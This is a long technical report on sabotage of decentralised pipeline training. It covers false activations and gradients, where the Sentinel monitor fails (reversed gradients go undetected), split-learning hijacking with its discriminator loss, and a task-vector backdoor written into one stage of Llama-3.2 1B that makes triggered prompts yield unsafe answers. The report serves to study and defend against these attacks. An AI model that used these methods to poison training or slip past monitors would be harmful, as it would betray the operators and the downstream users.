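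The results do not establish which attack is worse. Lu and colleagues tested their defence against the forward attack because of its "greater impact". At a rate of 0.7, it did more harm to GPT2-1.5B than the backward attack on all three text datasets. But for OPT-350M, the backward attack was far worse on WikiText and about equal on the other two.

### Why the next stage cannot tell

In the three-stage example, stage 3 received $-2$ when the honest value was 2. But an honest stage 2 would also have sent $-2$ if stage 1 had sent it $-1$. Stage 3 receives only the product of stage 2's input and weight, so to verify the value it would have to obtain both and repeat the multiplication.

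Lu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to having no other values to compare against, since they assume that most operators can afford only one pipeline. A receiver could not prove that their example, a vector of zeros, was false, but it would be very unusual, and an observer with a record of earlier traffic could notice it. Negated activations can also stand out, because some numbers in an activation tend to keep the same sign across texts. Dolatabadi and colleagues' detector uses such statistics and can flag crude tampering without repeating any computation, but it needs trusted machines between the stages.

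### Rechecking a neighbour's work

Lu and colleagues defend against this by repeating a stage's calculation at the next stage. Stage 4, for example, also holds a copy of stage 3's layers. Stage 3 sends its input along with its output, and stage 4 runs the copy on that input to check whether it gets the same output. Stage 3 could evade this check by making up an input and processing it correctly, so stage 2 also sends its output directly to stage 4, which compares it with the input that stage 3 reported.

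If stage 4 raises an alarm, there are three suspects. Stage 3 may have sent a false output, stage 4 may have made up the alarm, or stage 2 may have sent one vector to stage 3 and a different one to stage 4. A trusted central server rules out stage 2. Each stage sends its output once, to the server, and the server forwards the same copy to everyone who needs it. But the server only relays messages. It does not hold the layers, so it cannot repeat stage 3's calculation, and it has no way to choose between stage 3's output and stage 4's complaint. (At the end of the pipeline the ambiguity disappears. If the last stage raises the alarm, the stage before it must be at fault, because the last stage is honest by assumption.)

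The server therefore bypasses both suspects for that iteration and passes stage 2's output straight to stage 5. Restarting the iteration would be simpler, but it would waste the work already done. The drawback of bypassing both is that every alarm removes an honest peer along with the hostile one. In a six-stage pipeline, a hostile peer could remove a third of the model from an iteration just by reporting its neighbour.

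Lu and colleagues claim that the check detects tampering with 100% certainty, but they argue this from the design and did not test the detector separately. The argument assumes only one hostile stage at a time, because an alarm depends on the checking peer being honest. It also assumes that the two copies of a stage's layers stay identical, though they do not explain how the copies receive their updates. If stage 3 supplied the updates, it could falsify its own layers and the copy together, and the outputs would still match. Stage 4 could compute the updates itself, because it has stage 3's input and computed the activation gradient that stage 3 received, but it would then be doing stage 3's backward pass as well. The pipeline also ran on four types of GPU, which can round the same calculation slightly differently, so the comparison would need to allow for small differences.

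Even if all of this works, each peer has to store the weights of two stages, when the reason for using a pipeline is that memory is short. Dolatabadi and colleagues say full duplication would also halve the system's throughput, because with 320 peers, 160 would train the model and the other 160 would repeat their work.

### How later researchers judged the attack

Three of the original researchers soon played down the threat. In their 2025 paper on stealing training text, Dai and colleagues wrote that the forward attack was impractical because detection methods could easily counter it, and that it was unrealistic to assume an attacker could control any stage. Their own attack, which reads activations without changing anything, was partly a response to these weaknesses.

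Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, credit Lu and colleagues with the first attack on pipeline parallelism but make a similar criticism of it. Anyone who watches the loss or the model's performance will notice that something is wrong, although this doesn't show which peer is responsible. An operator would be unlikely to miss a loss of 7.66 instead of 3.39. Ersoy and colleagues set out to build an attack that leaves the loss almost unchanged, and produced what they describe as the first backdoor inserted through a pipeline stage.

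A saboteur doesn't mind being noticed, so the bigger uncertainty is whether the results carry over to the large open runs of 2026. Lu and colleagues compared the two attacks on models of at most 1.5 billion weights, tested their defence on models of at most 7 billion, and trained no model from scratch. Most importantly, they used a single pipeline, which gave the hostile stage control over every text in an attacked iteration. In SWARM or Agora, other replicas of the same stage would be processing other texts honestly. Dolatabadi and colleagues later tried both attacks under those conditions, training a model from scratch with eight replicas of every stage.

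## Seven kinds of tampering tested in a replicated pipeline

The two attacks that Lu and colleagues tried do very different amounts of damage when every stage has honest replicas. Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research included both in a much larger set of experiments, published in March 2026. When hostile peers reversed the sign of their activations, the model's final loss rose only from 3.82 to 4.11. When they sent random numbers upstream as gradients, the loss rose to 9.60, which left the model useless.

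The model was a Llama-3 transformer with 0.6 billion weights, trained from scratch on web text. Each of its 16 layers was a stage with 8 replicas, and the team simulated the resulting 128 peers on a few GPU servers. The peers in the stages at either end were honest. In each of the other stages, two of the eight peers were hostile, and the published detection rates imply 24 hostile peers in all. All peers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps. The hostile peers then began to attack in groups of six, all using the same kind of false message. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, or about half a billion tokens.

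Two hostile peers out of eight are a minority in any one stage, but each text passes through every stage. The simulated pipeline was a fixed grid in which a micro-batch stayed in one row of replicas from start to finish. Six hostile peers in random positions are in 4.4 of the 8 rows on average, so more than half of the texts pass through at least one of them. If all 24 hostile peers are active, the chance that a given row contains none is $(3/4)^{12}$, or about 3%.

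### The false messages

Let $x$ be the correct vector, either an activation or an activation gradient. A hostile peer can replace it with a constant (all zeros or all ones) or with random numbers of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It can scale $x$, by $-1$ in these tests, or flip the sign of each entry with a fixed probability. It can add random noise to $x$, which Dolatabadi and colleagues call a bias, or send the vector from 100 steps earlier. Finally, it can send noise with the same mean and spread as a genuine message. They adapted this last attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which used small, well-chosen changes to get past the defences of data-parallel training.

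The table gives the final validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) for undefended runs on C4, a collection of web pages. The clean run ended at 3.82.

| Kind of tampering | What the peer sends | Loss, false activations | Loss, false gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, zeros | $0$ | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Constant, ones | $1$ | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Random | $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ | 7.78 | 9.60 |
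| Scaled | $-x$ | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Sign-flipped, 1% of entries | $\pm x$ | 4.67 | 3.98 |
| Sign-flipped, 10% | $\pm x$ | 4.62 | 3.99 |
| Sign-flipped, 30% | $\pm x$ | 4.57 | 3.93 |
| Biased | $x + \sigma\varepsilon$ | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| Delayed | $x_{t-100}$ | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| Noise matched to normal statistics | $\mu + z\,(\sigma \odot \varepsilon)$ | 7.68 | 4.17 to 4.22 |

(In the last row, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the genuine vector and $z$ sets how far the noise may stray. The team tried three values.)

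Runs with four very different kinds of false activation (ones, random numbers, old activations and matched noise) ended with almost the same loss, between 7.68 and 7.78. All four contain essentially no information about the current text. An activation from 100 steps ago is real, but it belongs to a different text, so it is no more use to the next stage than random numbers. The last stages can then do little better than predict tokens by how common they are, which probably explains the loss near 7.7 and may also explain the matching scores of Lu and colleagues' ruined OPT models. Reversed, partly flipped or noisy activations still contain much of what the next stage needs, and those runs ended between 3.89 and 4.67.

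The runs with zeros ended at a loss of 11.761 on all three text collections in the tests (C4, FineWeb and OpenWebText). This matches the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among Llama-3's 128,256 tokens, which is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. Llama layers have no constant terms, so if zeros go in, zeros come out, and every token ends up with the same probability whatever the weights are. This happens to a validation text only if a hostile peer handles it, so the hostile peers were probably still sending zeros in every row of the grid while the team measured the loss. If so, we can't tell from the loss how badly the weights were damaged.

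The other false activations would also spoil both the training and the validation measurement, whereas false gradients can spoil only the training, because validation has no backward pass. The two columns of the table are therefore not quite comparable.

The sign-flip results are also odd. On all three text collections, flipping 1% of the signs did more harm than flipping 30%, and flipping all of them did the least, for both activations and gradients. Flipping all the activations may do less harm because attention compares tokens by multiplying queries with keys, and if both change sign, their product stays the same. That doesn't explain why flipping 1% is worse than flipping 30%, which Dolatabadi and colleagues do not comment on.

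### Do activation attacks do more harm?

Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the same technique can wreck training when applied to activations but barely affect it when applied to activation gradients. They explain that activations are much larger, so an attacker can disturb them by a larger amount, and that the damage spreads to every stage instead of only those upstream.

False activations did more harm than false gradients in eight of the twelve variants. In the other four (ones, random numbers, bias and delay), false gradients did more harm, sometimes much more. Adding noise to activations raised the loss by 0.07, while adding noise to gradients took it to 10.81. False gradients did more harm in the same four variants on both FineWeb and OpenWebText, so this is unlikely to be chance.

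In three of these cases, the difference in size counts against the team's explanation. Ones, and random numbers of about that size, don't scale with the vector they replace. They may disturb an activation only moderately, but they are orders of magnitude larger than a gradient's correct entries. The added noise must also have been much larger than the gradients, because the team's detector banned the peers that added it after a single step on average, which it does only when a message deviates by about 100 times the permitted amount.

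Neither size nor reach explains why delay left the loss at 10.16, since a gradient from 100 steps ago has a fairly ordinary size and reaches no further than any other false gradient. Stale corrections may make the weights overshoot. Suppose a weight is too low. An up-to-date gradient raises it until it is right, but a gradient that is 100 steps old keeps raising it for another 100 steps, and then lowers it for too long. Matched noise has a similar size but changes direction at every step, so it would mostly cancel out, and it raised the loss only to about 4.2. The experiments do not test this conjecture.

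### What averaging and Adam may absorb

Replacing gradients with zeros or flipping their signs did surprisingly little harm. Averaging over replicas and the Adam optimizer could together explain this, but that is an inference, because Dolatabadi and colleagues did not isolate either effect.

Suppose all eight replicas would honestly compute a gradient of 1 for some weight. The average falls to 7/8 if one replica receives zeros from downstream, which make its weight gradient zero, and to 6/8 if it receives a reversed gradient instead. Either way the average keeps the right sign, and its smaller size has little effect on Adam's steps, because a constant factor cancels when Adam divides its average gradient $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves this for a factor that applies from the first step, with gradient clipping inactive and Adam's small constant $\epsilon$ set to zero. An attack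 starts mid-run, so the cancellation isn't immediate. When a steady gradient suddenly grows, the formula in *CreditFilter* gives larger steps at first, which return to their old size as Adam's running averages catch up. The effect of a sudden drop should wear off in the same way.

This protection is incomplete because real gradients vary. *Making Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent Work for Transformers* (2019) points out that Adam slows down when gradients vary more around the same average. A gradient that alternates between 0 and 2 has an average of 1 but a mean square of 2, so Adam's steps are only about 0.7 times as large as for a steady 1. Sign flips and matched noise add this kind of variation. They would slow learning without reversing it, which fits final losses of 3.9 to 4.2.

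No similar protection exists against a gigantic gradient. If one replica contributes 1,000 and the other seven contribute 1 each, the average is about 126, and nearly all of it comes from the attacker. Adam brings the step back to a normal size, but the attacker still controls its direction. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a harmless version of this effect in a model trained on three data sources of very different scale. Even with Adam, the model learned the largest-scale source in about 10 steps and the smallest in about 105. Clipping doesn't help much either. Dolatabadi and colleagues clipped gradients to a norm of 1.0, but this shrinks the honest contributions along with the false one.

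Averaging does little to dilute false activations, because replicas combine only their weight gradients. When a text passes through a hostile peer, there is no honest copy of its activations to average with, so the next stage receives the false vector at full strength. This may explain better than sheer size why false activations did more harm in eight of the variants.

### How Sentinel monitors the messages

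Dolatabadi and colleagues' defence, Sentinel, puts trusted machines called verifiers between the stages and routes every message through them. Each verifier keeps running averages of the activations and gradients that cross its boundary, first built up during the 1,000 honest steps. It compares each new message with the relevant average on four measures: the average absolute difference, the distance between the two vectors after adjusting them to a common mean and spread, the share of entries with a different sign, and the distance between their overall distributions. For each measure, the verifier sets the permitted range from the recent deviations of peers that passed the check, so the range adjusts during training. A message outside any of the four ranges counts as a violation. The checks need little enough computation to run on an ordinary CPU, but they can detect only whether a message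 is unusual, so a wrong message that stays within all four ranges passes.

In the tests with false activations on C4, Sentinel caught all 24 hostile peers in eleven of the twelve variants and 22 of them in the other, and the final losses were between 3.81 and 3.84. The team also tried a harder mixture, in which three of the eight peers in a stage were hostile and each used a randomly chosen attack on either activations or gradients. Sentinel caught 92% of them, and the loss ended at 3.83. It also caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew how the detector worked.

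### How honest peers come under suspicion

An honest peer that gets a corrupted input may well produce an odd output. Marking micro-batches as tainted protects that peer only if a verifier notices the false message at the first boundary. If the verifier misses it, the next stage's peer treats the message as clean, and the first peer whose output leaves the permitted range may be an honest one.

In some tests, Sentinel flagged many honest peers. When hostile peers training on FineWeb flipped 10% of the signs in their activations, Sentinel caught all 24, but its precision was 51%, so it also flagged 23 honest peers. With delayed activations in a model with 1.2 billion weights, it flagged five honest peers for every three hostile ones. It also flagged more honest peers when more than about 60% of the hostile peers acted together, or when the team switched it on before training had settled.

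Sentinel bans a peer immediately only for an extreme deviation. Otherwise, it bans a peer after five violations, and it cancels one violation after 100 clean steps. The five-violation threshold should protect an honest peer that occasionally produces a strange output, but it would do little for an honest peer just downstream of an undetected attacker in a fixed grid, because that peer gets tainted input at every step and could reach five violations almost at once.

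Random routing, as in SWARM, extends the same risk to every peer in the next stage, and an undetected attacker's messages also enter the running averages that all the verifiers use for comparison. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that Sentinel could flag all the honest peers in a stage. When they ran SWARM on 128 separate cloud machines for 2,500 steps, Sentinel flagged no honest peers, though it missed a quarter of the hostile peers in one test and a third in another. In these runs the verifiers replaced tainted gradients with zeros, which the team found more stable than substituting a running average. This is consistent with the undefended tests, where zero gradients had little effect.

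Mistaken bans also weaken the detector, because it relies on an honest majority in each stage. If a stage has five honest and three hostile peers, two mistaken bans leave three of each. A ban based on statistics alone is therefore risky, especially in stages with few replicas, where each honest peer is a larger share of the total.

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues propose a different way to identify attackers in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), which describes the system behind Cruz's run. Their scheme records which peers handled each text and what its loss was, then compares the average loss for each peer. Every text takes a random path, so honest peers share only some of their texts with an attacker, and the attacker has the highest average loss. Quinque and colleagues simulated 5 layers with 5 peers each, a normal loss of 4.5 and attackers that raise it by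 10%. With one attacker, these numbers give an average loss of 4.95 for the attacker, 4.59 for honest peers in other layers, which share a fifth of their texts with it, and 4.5 for honest peers in its own layer, which share none.

This was a toy model with made-up losses, and Quinque and colleagues left the scheme out of IOTA's first release. The scheme also needs random routing, because in a fixed grid every peer in a row would have the same average. As simulated, it would miss false gradients, because a false gradient doesn't change the loss of the text it comes from.

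### What Sentinel missed

Sentinel never caught a reversed or sign-flipped gradient on C4 or FineWeb. The four C4 runs ended at a loss of 3.89 to 3.99 with the detector running, much the same as without it. On OpenWebText, it caught four of the 24 peers that flipped 1% of signs, after more than 1,500 steps on average, and one of the 24 that flipped 10%, after 2,646 steps. It also flagged 29 honest peers in the first run and 18 in the second. Both runs ended with a slightly higher loss than the same attacks without a detector.

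The likely reason is that gradients from different texts vary so much that their running average is close to zero. A reversed gradient would then be no further from the average than the correct one. Activations have more consistent signs, so a reversal is easy to spot.

Sentinel also had trouble detecting gradients replaced by matched noise. On C4, it caught 18 or 19 of the 24 peers, after 100 to 230 steps on average, and the loss still ended at 3.94 to 3.97. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, it missed every peer that added noise to gradients, and the loss was 3.81 instead of 3.72.

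Dolatabadi and colleagues go too far in arguing that attacks which escape detection have a negligible effect on training. The undetected sign flips on C4 raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17, whereas the loss varied by less than 0.01 when the team repeated two of its other tests with five random seeds. The team supports its claim with a plot of more than 75 attack set-ups and with the convergence proof. The plot does show that Sentinel tended to catch the most damaging attacks. But the proof's amplification bound fails in the worked example, and the proof assumes a simpler optimizer than the AdamW that the team used.

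A longer run helps estimate how much extra training the tampering makes necessary. The same model, trained cleanly on C4, reached a loss of 3.82 after 5,000 steps and 3.35 after 30,000. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, a model whose loss is 0.17 higher needs nearly twice as many steps to catch up, and one whose loss is 0.07 higher needs about a third more. This is a rough estimate from two runs, but nearly doubling the training bill without being caught would serve a saboteur who wants to waste other people's money.

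It is also unclear how the gap would develop, because 5,000 steps gave the model less than one token of text per weight. Dolatabadi and colleagues did run attacks for 30,000 steps with Sentinel switched on, and the 0.6-billion-weight model ended within about 0.01 of the clean loss on all three text collections. In those runs, however, only one randomly chosen peer attacked at a time, with a randomly chosen method. They do not show what a group of peers could do by sending reversed gradients for the whole of a long run. (A smaller model, NanoGPT, ended 0.10 behind its clean run on C4 under the same conditions.)

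Average loss is also a poor measure of harm if the attacker wants something other than disruption. Every attack in these tests aimed to interrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues say that backdoors remain a separate threat. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues inserted hardly changed the validation loss. Earlier, Baruch and colleagues had shown that small changes in data-parallel training could pass every defence of the time and plant backdoors in image classifiers without hurting their accuracy.

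## Steering the layers upstream with false gradients: the split-learning attack

The false gradients in Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests were meant only to disrupt training. A hostile peer can also send the correct gradient of a different loss, so that the upstream stages train normally but on a task the attacker chose. Security researchers have studied this attack since 2020 in split learning, which is in effect a very short pipeline.

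Split learning lets organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. The data owner, called the client, keeps the first few layers, and a server holds the rest. The client runs its data through its layers and sends the activations to the server, usually with the labels. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss and returns the activation gradient, which the client uses to update its own layers. If there are several clients, they take turns, and each passes its updated layers to the next. In pipeline terms, the client is stage 1 and the server is the last stage, which nobody checks.

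### How the server hijacks the client's layers

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced feature-space hijacking, an attack in which the server tries to recover the client's private images. The server first trains two small networks on public images of the same general kind, such as other people's faces. An encoder $E$ turns an image into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector back into the image. The server then drops the agreed task and sends gradients that push the client's layers to produce vectors like the encoder's. Once they do, the decoder can turn the client's activations back into pictures.

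The server can't simply compare the client's vector for an image with the encoder's vector for the same image, because it doesn't have the image. It therefore trains a third network, a discriminator $D$, to estimate the probability that a vector came from the encoder. Write $f$ for the client's layers. The discriminator learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log\big(1 - D(E(x_{\text{pub}}))\big) + \log D(f(x_{\text{priv}})),$$

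which pushes $D$ towards 1 for the encoder's vectors and towards 0 for the client's. The client receives the gradient of a different loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(x_{\text{priv}}))\big),$$

which is low when the discriminator mistakes the client's vectors for the encoder's. The labels and the agreed task appear nowhere in $\mathcal{L}_f$. The server doesn't need to know the client's weights or even the design of its layers, because it differentiates only with respect to the activations it received.

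Pasquini and colleagues accurately reconstructed handwritten digits and pictures of clothing within about 1,000 training iterations, and celebrity faces within about 3,000. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but made little difference to the final pictures. The server could reconstruct a digit that was missing from its own public images. In a variant, the server replaced the decoder with a classifier and steered the client's layers towards exposing a single attribute. It could then tell men from women in the client's photographs with over 90% accuracy.

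Stealing the training data would be pointless in a pipeline that trains on public web text. The attacker's ability to steer the upstream layers matters more here, and it doesn't depend on what the attacker wants to do with the result.

### Who chooses a stage's objective

A stage computes its weight gradient by multiplying the activation gradient it receives by its own derivatives. Suppose the gradient it receives is the derivative of some other loss $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$. Then

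$$\left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial \theta_s}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \tilde{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial h_s} = \frac{\partial \tilde{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial \theta_s},$$

so the stage computes exactly the right weight gradient for $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$. It also sends the derivative of $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ upstream, where every earlier stage does the same. Whoever supplies the activation gradient therefore chooses the training objective of all the stages before it. The receiver can't reject a single message as mathematically impossible, either. Any vector $v$ of the right shape is the gradient of some function of $h_s$, for example $v \cdot h_s$.

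In the three-stage network from the worked example, suppose stage 2 is trying to make stage 1 output 5. It ignores the gradient from stage 3 and sends stage 1 $g_1 = h_1 - 5$, the derivative of $\tfrac12(h_1 - 5)^2$. Stage 1's weight rises from 1 to 1.4, then to 1.76, and after 50 steps it is 4.98. If stage 2 also shrinks its own weight so that it always sends 2 downstream, stage 3 learns a weight of 1.5, the output reaches 3 and the loss falls to zero. The loss curve would not show that stage 1 had been trained to output 5.

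A hostile last stage has the most power. It computes the loss, so every other stage learns from a gradient it supplies, and it can train its own layers to fit the same false objective. It also reports the loss. Pasquini and colleagues note that clients in split learning rely on the server even for the validation error, so a dishonest server can decide how long they keep training. In language modelling, the labels are the training text shifted by one token, so the last stage can read each text and apply a different objective to different texts. In Pluralis-8B, the operator kept control of this stage, whereas IOTA's design gives it to ordinary participants.

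A middle stage has less control because it can choose the objective only for the stages upstream, while those downstream still learn from the true loss. Unless it can infer the text or the labels, it also has to define its objective in terms of the activations it sees. Pasquini and colleagues claim that hijacking works from any position in a longer chain, because the attacker can discard the gradient it receives and send its own. They argue this from the protocol, but their main experiments have only a client and a server.

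In one version of split learning, the server holds the middle layers. The client keeps the first and last layers and computes the loss itself, so it never has to share its labels. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the server can train a separate network to keep that loss falling while it sends hijacking gradients to the first layers. Their claim is plausible because the steered activations still contain plenty of information about the input. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) tested whether a client could notice bad training by fitting a simple classifier to its own activations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier scored 28.3% after honest training and 28.9% after the server had trained on random labels.

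The training data limits what the attacker can teach the upstream layers. For each input, a weight's gradient is the incoming gradient multiplied by the value that enters that weight, and the attacker controls only the incoming gradient. If a pattern never occurs in the data, weights whose inputs are nonzero only when that pattern appears get a gradient of zero, whatever the attacker sends. Backdoors are therefore hard to plant this way, because the upstream layers must handle a trigger that is absent from their training data.

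### Attempts to plant a backdoor from the server

In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) tried two attack methods and concluded that split learning resists this kind of attack. Their trigger was a square of 8 by 8 random pixels, which is large for the small images they used. On handwritten digits, the attack's success rate sometimes reached 100%. On images of clothing and CIFAR-10, the attack mostly failed, although its success rate reached nearly 79% in a few runs with a single client and very few client layers.

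They attribute this to the limit just described: the client never processes the trigger, so its weights can't adapt to it. They think the digits were an exception because those images are so simple that the trigger passes intact through a few layers not trained on it and activates a backdoor in the server's own layers. In their initial experiments, with a trigger of only 4 by 4 pixels, the attack succeeded at most 30% of the time even on the digits.

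These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the first method hardly used the server's power to choose an objective. The server ran a second, secret client on poisoned images and sent both clients the gradient of a weighted sum of their losses, $\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}$. The poisoned loss doesn't depend on the honest client's activations, so if the server differentiated this sum in the usual way, the honest client received its ordinary gradient multiplied by $\alpha$. The false task could then affect that client only through changes in the server's weights. The second method used an autoencoder to make half of the client's activations look poisoned, and its success rate was close to zero in most cases.

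In *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the server trains honestly at first while building its own imitation of the client's layers. It does this using a few hundred to a few thousand images, some with a white square that serves as the backdoor trigger. It then uses a discriminator, as in feature-space hijacking, to push the client's layers towards the imitation, while still sending gradients for the real task. The backdoor worked on 91% to 97% of triggered images across four datasets, although the client had never processed one. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 5 percentage points.

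Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), in *IBAS*, got much worse results when they repeated this attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 87% to between 10% and 57%, depending on the trigger. In the worst case the backdoor succeeded every time, but a model that assigned every image to the attacker's target class would also score 100% on images with the trigger and 10% on clean images. The test suggests that the attack is fragile, but it doesn't refute the original numbers, because Xi and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a modified network.

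In Xi and colleagues' own method, the server replaces one activation in each batch of 32 and changes its label to the attacker's choice. It computes the replacement by running a triggered image through an imitation of the client's layers. Clean accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, and the backdoor worked in 78% to 99% of cases. It is unclear how much of this comes from steering the client's layers. The client applies the gradient for a replaced activation to its original, clean image, so the trigger still never enters its layers. When the imitation had only one convolutional layer and the client had three, the success rate dropped to between 3% and 19%. This is consistent with a backdoor that sits mostly in the server's layers and depends on the attacker knowing what the trigger looks like after the client's layers have processed it. A run with the client's layers frozen would have tested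 this, but they report none.

There is even less evidence about attacks by a server in the middle. *Dullahan* (2024) proposes a server-side backdoor for clients that keep their labels, the arrangement closest to a hostile middle stage.

### Detecting a false objective

Pasquini and colleagues doubted that clients could detect hijacking, since a client never has the whole network to test. Erdoğan and colleagues responded with SplitGuard, which relies on the fact that the hijacker's loss ignores the labels. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server's gradients then change in size and direction, while a hijacker's stay much the same. SplitGuard detected the attack in all of its test runs on four image datasets. Its most cautious decision rule raised no false alarms on the two easiest datasets, but it did in 2% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100,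 which has 100 classes. This rule needed more than half of the first pass through the data to reach a decision. The fastest rule raised false alarms in 90% of honest runs on CIFAR-100.

In *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed how a server can get around this. It trains a legitimate model on the side, uses it to spot the mislabelled samples, and returns honest gradients for those. The researchers then proposed a detector that doesn't interfere with training. If the server is really training a classifier, the gradients for two images with the same label should be more alike than those for images with different labels. In a hijacked run, their similarity doesn't depend on the labels in this way. On all four datasets in the main test, the detector flagged the original attack at step 59, the first step at which it could decide. It also caught a server that gave the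 real task 80% of the weight in a mixture of true and false gradients.

*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) has the client briefly train a private copy of the whole network on 1% of its data to learn what honest gradients look like, then apply a standard outlier detector. This caught every run of the plain hijacking attack and of an earlier backdoor attack, with false alarms in 0% to 14% of honest runs. But all the attacks tested began at the start of training, and Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that their method and the two earlier detectors may not cope with a server that turns hostile later. In *Chronic Poisoning*, the server trains honestly for 10 to 50 passes through the data before it starts to implant the backdoor. Xi and colleagues argue from the design of their attack that it would also be hard for the earlier detectors to catch, but they report no test.

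None of these detectors would be easy to use in a language-model pipeline. A peer in a middle stage has no labels to randomise or to sort gradients by, and it can't train a private copy of the whole model because the model is too large for one peer. An operator who runs the first stage has the text, and therefore the labels, but would need to adapt methods built for ten or a hundred classes to a vocabulary of perhaps 128,000 tokens. Sentinel needs no labels, but it had trouble detecting false gradients of ordinary size, and Dolatabadi and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who pursued a consistent objective.

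### Does this work on large language models?

No one appears to have published a demonstration of steering a large language-model pipeline towards a chosen goal by gradients alone. Recent work on split learning mostly studies other attacks. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hijacking and the detectors for it, but *SecureSplit* (2026) and *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) defend against backdoors from hostile clients, who sit upstream. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers a hostile server and assumes it knows the client's weights at every step, but this server follows the protocol and only tries to reconstruct the private text.

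The image experiments differ greatly from a run like Pluralis-8B. The client usually held a few convolutional layers, which the server could steer with a discriminator within a few thousand steps. Nobody has shown that the same approach works on billions of weights in several transformer stages, or on a model that is already well trained. The server also saw every activation the client produced and could use them to train its discriminator or its imitation of the client, whereas a peer in a replicated stage sees only the micro-batches routed to it.

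Replication also dilutes the false objective. Suppose stage 1 has eight replicas that average their gradients. Seven receive honest gradients that pull a weight towards 1, and the eighth receives false gradients that pull it towards 5, with the same strength at the same distance. The weight settles at 1.5, only an eighth of the way from 1 to 5. Larger false gradients would move it further but would be easier for a detector like Sentinel to detect.

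An eighth may still be enough for a backdoor, because a large network can often learn a rare extra behaviour while still doing its main task. Xi and colleagues found that their attack kept a high success rate when the server replaced only one activation in 128. But that server also owned all the later layers and could build the backdoor there. A middle peer owns only one replica of one stage, and averaging with honest replicas keeps moving that stage's weights back towards the real task.

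## A backdoor written into the weights of one stage

A malicious peer has trouble teaching a backdoor to the stages upstream because their training text never contains the trigger, but it can write one into its own weights. In April 2026, Ersoy and colleagues showed that this works on a small language model, with an attacker who controlled only one middle stage and saw neither the input nor the output text. When prompts contained the trigger word, 94% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with about 20% after the same training without an attack.

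### How the attack works

The setting is post-training, in which a client trains a finished model further for some purpose. Ersoy and colleagues used Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights that already follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests. They split it into four stages, made the second one malicious, and fine-tuned the model on finance data for 750 steps. They used Llama Guard 3, another Meta model, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

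Before the run begins, the attacker downloads the public base model and trains a private copy, which gives it access to the whole network and lets it choose the training text. It freezes three of the stages and trains only the one it expects to hold, using examples that pair triggered prompts with unsafe answers and other prompts with safe ones. It then subtracts the stage's original weights from the trained ones.

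The result is a task vector, a concept from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are a model's weights before fine-tuning on some task and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ its weights afterwards, the task vector is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Adding $\lambda\tau$ to the weights of a model with the same architecture moves its behaviour towards the task if $\lambda$ is positive and away from it if $\lambda$ is negative. For example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

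During the real run, the hostile stage adds its task vector to its own weights in small portions. Between additions it follows the protocol. Once it has added the whole vector, its weights are

$$\theta_s = \theta_s^{\text{base}} + \tau_s + \text{(the sum of its ordinary training updates)}.$$

The attacker needs to know the base model because a task vector is a difference from particular starting weights. Ilharco and colleagues combined only models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Here the other three stages start from the same weights as the attacker's private copy, and fine-tuning probably doesn't move them far enough to make the vector useless.

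### Why one stage is enough

The model's computation on a prompt passes through every stage, so a backdoor in one stage's weights can affect the output. In a small extension of the three-stage network, stage 1 sends two numbers instead of one: $a$, which carries the ordinary content, and $t$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Stage 2 computes $h_2 = 2a + wt$, where honest training has left $w$ at 0. Stage 3 multiplies by 1.

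Now the owner of stage 2 sets $w$ to $-4$. If $a = 1$, the network still outputs 2 without the trigger, but outputs $2 - 4 = -2$ with it. Stages 1 and 3 have not changed. The attacker doesn't need to see the text, because the altered weights respond to a pattern in the activations that stage 1 already produces.

Honest training won't remove the backdoor, because $t$ is 0 for every training text without the trigger, which makes the gradient for $w$ 0 too. The same limit makes a backdoor hard to plant with false gradients.

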